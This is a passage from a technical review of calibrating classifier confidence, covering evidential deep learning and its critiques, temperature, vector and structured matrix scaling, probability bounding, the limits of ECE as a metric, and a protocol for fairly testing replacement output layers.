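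In their example, a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, or 700 times in 1,000. Under a uniform prior, the Bayesian posterior is a Dirichlet with parameters (8, 4) in the first case and (701, 301) in the second, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.014. A loss averaged over the Dirichlet, without a penalty, has its minimum at an infinitely sharp peak at 0.7 in both cases. Any spread around 0.7 raises the average loss, so minimizing it makes the learner overconfident.

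A penalty prevents this, but then the penalty decides the answer. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the best possible output for a broad class of these methods. With the expected cross-entropy and a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the distance from the flat Dirichlet, it is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,P(k \mid x)$$

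For a fixed $\lambda$, the number of training examples does not affect the predicted distribution. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the same proportion of heads, the coin gets (8, 4) after both 10 and 1,000 tosses. Setting $\lambda$ to one over the number of tosses would recover the exact posterior. This does not work for photographs, because almost every photograph is unique. The number of other photographs that count as evidence about a given one depends on an assumption about similarity, which a single $\lambda$ cannot express.

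For an image that everyone would label "pedestrian", with three classes, the formula gives:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Best parameters | Confidence | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | (11, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | (101, 1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | (10001, 1, 1) | 0.9998 | 0.0003 |

Confidence changes along with uncertainty, so a large penalty makes even a perfectly trained network underconfident. The reversed prior network follows the same formula on familiar inputs, with its chosen sharpness in place of $1/\lambda$.

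Sensoy and colleagues' own penalty differs in that it does not apply to evidence for the true class. For a clearly labelled pedestrian, their loss falls from 0.064 to 0.001 as the evidence rises from 9 to 99. The loss is lowest at infinite evidence, where $u = 0$, however few pedestrians the network was trained on.

Shen and colleagues confirmed the main prediction by training on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy rose with more data, but the reported uncertainty stayed almost constant. They also found errors in two of Bengs and colleagues' proofs, which take the entropy of an infinitely sharp distribution to be zero instead of minus infinity. Correcting this invalidates one theorem, about very small penalties. The claim that uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data still holds, and Shen and colleagues prove it for any positive penalty.

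Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a standard for what the uncertainty should be. It is the variation in predictions for one input across networks trained on many separately drawn training sets of the same size. This variation normally shrinks as the training sets grow, so a fixed target cannot match it at every size.

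### Replies to the objection

Liu and colleagues accept that the uncertainty does not vanish with more data, but deny that it should. They interpret the layer as performing a generalised Bayesian update, in which the evidence acts as an input-dependent count and $1/\lambda$ sets the influence of an observation relative to the prior. The resulting uncertainty measures how spread out the class probabilities are for a given input with the weights fixed, so it excludes uncertainty about the weights.

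They support this with an experiment on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. As corruption increased, $u$ rose similarly to two standard measures of the Dirichlet's spread, while disagreement within an ensemble changed differently. The agreement is weak evidence because all three measures come from the same Dirichlet and are roughly proportional to $1/S$, so they would agree even if the network's $S$ were badly wrong. The reply makes the mathematics coherent but gives users no basis for choosing $\lambda$.

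Another defence is purely practical. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, states that, in theory, its training does not lead to the right distribution. It still treats the output as a useful proxy for uncertainty, as long as a penalty and early stopping keep the distribution from collapsing to a point.

Shen and colleagues partly share this view. They regard these methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, whose score is in effect the logarithm of $S$. If the evidence is the exponential of the logit, this is nearly the score that separated the two CIFAR-100 photographs in Akhavan Attar and colleagues' example. Detection requires a large gap in $S$ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, smaller penalties, which allow larger values of $S$, always improved detection. The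 *probly* results show that such a detector can still perform poorly.

Other methods give the evidence a firmer basis. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proposes counts that depend on the density of the data. Shen and colleagues trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then taught a single Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Those predictions give the Dirichlet network the draws that labels lack. It was best or nearly best at detecting both unfamiliar images and its own errors, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. It needs only one pass at test time, but all the other networks have to be trained first. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) gives another reason to copy an ensemble, which is that an ordinary prior network is typically only as accurate as a single network.

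### The softmax as an evidential classifier

Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* that a softmax network belongs to a simplified version of this family. If the evidence is the exponential of the logit, $e_k = e^{z_k}$, and the added 1 is left out, so that $\alpha_k = e_k$, then the class probability $\alpha_k/S$ is exactly the softmax. The proof takes one line, and the definition includes any layer that makes scores positive and divides them by their sum.

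It does, however, isolate the effect of the 1 that the original evidential layer adds. For the image at the kerb, with logits of 4, 1 and 2, the added 1 lowers the confidence from 0.844 to 0.821. For logits of −6, −9 and −8, the softmax confidence is again 0.844, but the added 1 lowers it to 0.334, and $u$ is 0.999. The added 1 makes the output depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards.

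Hayta and colleagues also simplify the loss by evaluating it once, at the Dirichlet's mean, instead of averaging it over the Dirichlet. This "plug-in" loss is $-\log(\alpha_y/S)$ for cross-entropy, and for squared error it drops the variance term. They prove that the difference between the plug-in and averaged losses shrinks in proportion to $1/(S+1)$ for squared error, and at a similar rate for cross-entropy as long as the true class's probability stays above some fixed value. But the squared error itself can shrink just as fast. For evidence of (99, 0, 0) and a correct label, the variance term still makes up 39% of the averaged loss, so experiments are needed to tell whether dropping it affects training.

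Their experiment used recordings of 30 spoken words and the same backbone for every network. Each network's most uncertain predictions were rejected until 99.9% of the rest were correct. The table shows the share of all recordings that were kept and classified correctly, averaged over five runs. "Entropy" ranks predictions by the entropy of the class probabilities, and "$u$" by total evidence.

| Output and loss | Accuracy, nothing withheld | Entropy | $u$ |
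|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 97.2% | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax, cross-entropy and penalty | 96.8% | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Evidential, averaged cross-entropy | 96.7% | 75.6% | 47.1% |
| Evidential, averaged cross-entropy and penalty | 96.9% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Evidential, plug-in cross-entropy | 96.8% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The plain softmax, ranked by entropy, had the best averages. Its lead over the plug-in version is within the variation between runs, but nothing suggests that the evidential layer improved on it. Averaging the loss over the Dirichlet had no clear benefit either.

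The penalty raised the result for $u$ on the softmax network from 62.0% to 80.4% without any change to the output function. This counts against the idea that these methods work because they replace the softmax. Even with the penalty, $u$ did not do better than the entropy of the plain softmax.

The experiment covers one dataset and only familiar inputs, and it measures ranking, not calibration. The added 1 could still be useful for unfamiliar inputs if their logits are low overall. One could test this by training the same network with and without the added 1, using the same penalty, and comparing AUROC on unfamiliar inputs and ECE on familiar ones.

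## Keeping the softmax and rescaling its inputs

Keeping the trained softmax and adjusting the logits that go into it takes much less work than replacing the layer. Fitting the simplest adjustment, a single temperature, requires only the stored logits of some held-out examples, so a replacement layer is worth the extra work only if it does better than a single temperature.

### What one temperature can correct

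Suppose an image has logits of 3 for pedestrian, −1 for car and 2 for cyclist. The table shows its class probabilities under the unscaled softmax and at two temperatures.

| Temperature | Pedestrian | Car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.0003 | 0.119 |
| 1 (unscaled) | 0.721 | 0.013 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 0.574 | 0.078 | 0.348 |

Dividing the logits by the temperature $T$ raises the odds between any two classes to the power $1/T$. The odds of pedestrian against cyclist are 2.72 without scaling, 7.39 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.65 at a temperature of 2.

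The best temperature is easy to find because the NLL is a convex function of $1/T$. At the minimum its slope is zero, which gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

The left side is the mean logit of the true classes. The right side is the mean logit expected if each label were drawn from the scaled probabilities. In an overconfident network the right side is too large, and raising $T$ brings it down. But the equation only constrains an average over the held-out set, so it can hold while confidence is too high for some kinds of image and too low for others.

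If a two-class network's logits always differ by 4, its confidence is always 0.98. If it is right on 88% of clear images, the temperature fitted to those images is about 2, which lowers the confidence to 0.88. Now suppose the logits still differ by 4 in fog, but the network is right only 60% of the time. The correct temperature there would be about 10, which can't be inferred from the logits because they differ by the same amount as on clear images. An object from a class absent from the training data also gets a confidence of 0.88 if its logits differ by 4.

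In *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers*, Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that if a function of the logits has the lowest expected NLL of all such functions, its outputs are calibrated, however poorly the backbone was trained. The proof assumes that the held-out and test data follow the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues (2017) did.

*Beyond Accuracy* tests temperature scaling when that assumption fails. The researchers trained linear heads on 16 frozen image backbones, fitted each temperature on 400 clean satellite images, and then added synthetic cloud to the test images. At the third of five cloud levels, mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Temperature scaling slightly raised the ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for backbones pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The ECE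 on clean images was below 0.04 before scaling, so the fitted temperatures were probably close to one.

The same experiments included a Gaussian-process head with a linear kernel, which is in effect a Bayesian last layer. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A softmax with a deliberately high temperature would have a similar effect, so showing that the head reacts to cloud would require comparing it with a softmax whose temperature gives the same ECE on clean images.

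*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports the same failure in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, including with calibration methods designed for such networks.

### How much temperature scaling gains

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the most effective of the calibration methods they compared. Rahimi and colleagues later reported that, for a 110-layer ResNet of that generation, it reduced calibration error from 4.75% to 0.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.48% to 1.49% on CIFAR-100.

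More recent results on familiar data are similar. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), temperature scaling cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 4.16% to 1.14%. It helped less with networks trained using losses designed for calibration. It lowered the ECE of one from 1.28% to 1.01%, but raised that of the paper's own method from 0.65% to 0.68%.

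The broadest evidence comes from *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which tested dozens of calibration methods on nearly 2,000 model-dataset combinations. In 20 multiclass image-classification experiments, temperature scaling lowered the ECE by 8.6 percentage points on average and the Brier score by 0.041. For eight ImageNet networks, the reductions were 3.2 points and 0.003. In 84 experiments with recent models for tabular data, no method improved the mean Brier score by more than 0.0003, because there was little miscalibration to correct.

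### Vector and matrix scaling

The richer methods also end in a softmax, but apply a linear function to the logits first:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

Temperature scaling sets $b$ to zero and $W$ to the identity matrix divided by $T$. Vector scaling gives each class its own scale and constant, so $W$ is diagonal. This can correct errors that differ between classes, as *probly* explains. Matrix scaling allows any $W$, so the logit for car can also affect the score for cyclist.

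| Method | Numbers to fit for $K$ classes | With 3 classes | With 100 classes | Can the predicted class change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | 6 | 200 | Yes |
| Matrix scaling | $K(K+1)$ | 12 | 10,100 | Yes |
| Quadratic softmax | $K^3+K^2+K$ | 39 | 1,010,100 | Yes |

Suppose vector scaling adds 1.2 to the cyclist logit in the example with logits of 3, −1 and 2, and changes nothing else. The probabilities become 0.446, 0.008 and 0.545, so the prediction switches from pedestrian to cyclist. This change improves accuracy if the network's cyclist logits are generally too low, but reduces it if the added constant only fits random variation in the held-out data.

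That risk grows with the number of parameters. CIFAR experiments usually hold out 5,000 images. With 100 classes, that is 25 images per parameter for vector scaling but only half an image for matrix scaling. Guo and colleagues found vector scaling slightly worse than temperature scaling by ECE, according to *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019). Matrix scaling overfitted drastically. In Rahimi and colleagues' experiments with a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, matrix scaling reduced calibration error only from 6.54% to 5.36%, even with a penalty on its weights, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.79%.

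### Structured matrix scaling

In their paper on structured matrix scaling, Berta and colleagues argue that the extra flexibility is worth having as long as it is controlled. If the features of each class are Gaussian with equal covariances, matrix scaling is the correct way to calibrate a linear head. If the covariances are unequal, the correct calibration function also contains a quadratic term in the logits, as in the earlier derivation of the softmax.

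The derivation includes a quadratic term, but the multi-class method omits it because it would require over a million parameters with 100 classes. The researchers fitted the term only for two-class problems, where the whole function has three parameters.

Structured matrix scaling first applies a temperature. It then fits a weight matrix that starts from the identity, with separate penalties on the changes to the diagonal, on the off-diagonal entries and on the constants. Each penalty has a weight proportional to

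$$\frac{(\text{numbers in the group})^{\rho}}{n^{\tau}}$$

where $n$ is the number of held-out examples. If both exponents are 1, then 5,000 examples and 100 classes give a factor of 0.02 for the diagonal and 1.98 for the off-diagonal entries. With little data the penalties keep all changes near zero, which leaves ordinary temperature scaling. A simpler version, structured vector scaling, omits the off-diagonal entries.

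The table shows the change in NLL on test images, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Network and data | Temperature | Structured vector | Structured matrix | Matrix without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | −0.149 | −0.151 | −0.155 | −0.146 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | −0.602 | −0.608 | −0.608 | +35.361 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | −0.134 | −0.219 | −0.273 | +8.204 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | −0.047 | −0.049 | – | – |

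For the ResNets, a single temperature achieved at least 95% of the best improvement. For the small, older LeNet, the structured matrix doubled the gain. Neither form of matrix scaling was practical on ImageNet, where each would have about a million parameters.

CalArena gives the same ranking on a wider range of image networks. On average across its 20 experiments, structured matrix scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.052, compared with 0.048 for plain vector scaling and 0.041 for temperature scaling, and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Unpenalised matrix scaling made the Brier score worse by 0.10 and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

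Ensemble temperature scaling had the best Brier score on ImageNet. It averages the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original ones and a uniform distribution, with weights fitted on held-out data. It lowered the Brier score by 0.0042, compared with 0.0032 for a single temperature, without changing any predicted classes, but it lowered NLL by less than a single temperature did (0.026 against 0.040). The ML layer also mixes in a uniform distribution, but gives it a weight that varies with the input and depends on a hand-picked λ.

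CalArena also tested whether the overall level of the logits helps. Temperature scaling ignores this level, but vector scaling can respond to it when fitted on raw logits. On ImageNet, vector scaling did much worse with raw logits than with log softmax probabilities, which don't contain the level. On the smaller image tasks, the choice made no clear difference. These tests used only familiar images, so the level could still help to recognise unfamiliar ones.

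### Bounding the probabilities

Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Bounding*, keep every class probability between a lower bound $a$ and an upper bound $b$. Their box-constrained softmax solves

$$\max_{p}\; \sum_k z_k p_k - \sum_k p_k \log p_k \qquad \text{with } a \le p_k \le b,\;\; \sum_k p_k = 1$$

Without the bounds, the solution is the ordinary softmax. With them, some classes have probabilities equal to a bound, and the rest share what remains in proportion to $e^{z_k}$. For logits of 3 for pedestrian, −1 for car and 2 for cyclist, the softmax gives 0.721, 0.013 and 0.265. With a lower bound of 0.05 and an upper bound of 0.60, pedestrian drops to 0.60, car rises to 0.05 and cyclist gets the remaining 0.35.

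Probability bounding learns only $a$ and $b$, by minimising the loss on held-out data. The original top class always keeps the highest probability, but another class can tie with it if $b$ is one half or less. In the experiments, the bounds did not change the error rate of the plain or the temperature-scaled softmax. The table shows the ECE, averaged over ten runs.

| Data and held-out examples | Uncorrected | Bounds only | Temperature only | Both |
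|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10,000 | 21.51% | 8.56% | 2.60% | 2.38% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 7.84% | 5.98% | 1.51% | 1.50% |
| News texts in 20 classes, 1,132 | 28.95% | 12.04% | 6.23% | 5.75% |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 5.60% | 5.60% | 3.77% | 3.75% |

The bounds alone were much less effective than temperature scaling, and adding them to temperature scaling helped little. They did not help the ImageNet network, which was slightly underconfident, because a uniform lower bound raises only the small probabilities and so can never increase the confidence of a prediction.

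Unlike temperature scaling, the upper bound limits confidence on every input, however far from the training data. But a bound that suits familiar images may be close to 1, and all predictions that reach the bound get the same confidence, so their ranking is lost.

Making the temperature depend on the input improved calibration more. In the same experiments, a method that does this had an ECE of 1.45% on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.28% on CIFAR-100, again without changing the error rate. It is so a natural alternative to Bayesian last layers, whose averaging also amounts to an input-dependent temperature.

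### Why ECE alone can mislead

In a hypothetical two-class test set, half the images are clear and half are blurred. A softmax network has a confidence of 0.99 on the clear images and is right on 95% of them. On the blurred images, its confidence is 0.70 and it is right on 65%. A new layer makes the same predictions but assigns every image a confidence of 0.80.

| Output | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
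|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80% | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| New layer | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The new layer has a perfect ECE, but its confidence does not distinguish clear images from blurred ones. If a user of the softmax passes the less certain half of the images to a person, 95% of the remaining predictions will be correct. With the new layer, the user can only choose which half to pass on at random, and 80% of the remaining predictions will be correct.

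CalArena reports that a form of histogram binning lowered the ECE on ImageNet by 2.8 points, almost as much as temperature scaling did, but reduced accuracy by 74 points. The method sorts the scores for each class into ten bins with equally many images and replaces each score with the share of that bin's images that belong to the class. With 1,000 equally common classes, a bin holds 10% of the images and a class makes up 0.1%, so no score can exceed about 0.01 before normalisation. On average, an image falls into the top bin for 100 classes, which leaves the right class almost tied with many others. Confidence becomes tiny, and the ECE is low because accuracy falls close to it.

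For this reason, Berta and colleagues rank methods by the change in Brier score. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of the calibration of language models used as judges, also uses the Brier score and NLL as its main outcomes and ECE as a secondary check.

ECE is also biased in small samples, as Minderer and colleagues mention. If a bin holds 100 predictions from a perfectly calibrated classifier with a confidence of 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.03 between confidence and accuracy, and these gaps do not cancel across bins.

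### A fair test of a replacement layer

A convincing comparison needs the following steps:

1. Use the same backbone for every head. If the new head must train together with its backbone, train the softmax network with the same recipe and the same amount of computation, and repeat both runs several times.
2. Fit the temperature-scaled baseline properly. In Berta and colleagues' 1,365 tabular experiments, the original temperature-scaling code raised the mean NLL by 0.028 because its optimiser did not converge, while a better implementation lowered it by 0.015. (The original authors have since fixed the problem.)
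3. With few classes, include vector and matrix scaling as well, since they then fit far fewer numbers than the ML layer stores.
4. Choose all settings on validation data, with equal effort for each method. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) fixes the logits in advance and searches the settings of all tunable baselines under one protocol. It selects settings by ECE, however, and NLL or the Brier score would be a safer criterion.
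5. Fit a temperature to the new layer's output too, using the logarithms of its probabilities as logits. Comparing the two scaled versions shows whether the layer offers more than a better overall scale.
6. On familiar test data, report accuracy, NLL or Brier score, and ECE. Rescaling finished probabilities cannot add information about the classes, so any improvement it makes in the Brier score comes from calibration. This does not hold for a head that reads the feature vector.
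7. Without changing any settings, test on altered images and on unfamiliar inputs. For the unfamiliar ones, report AUROC and FPR@95, and use classes that played no part in choosing the settings.
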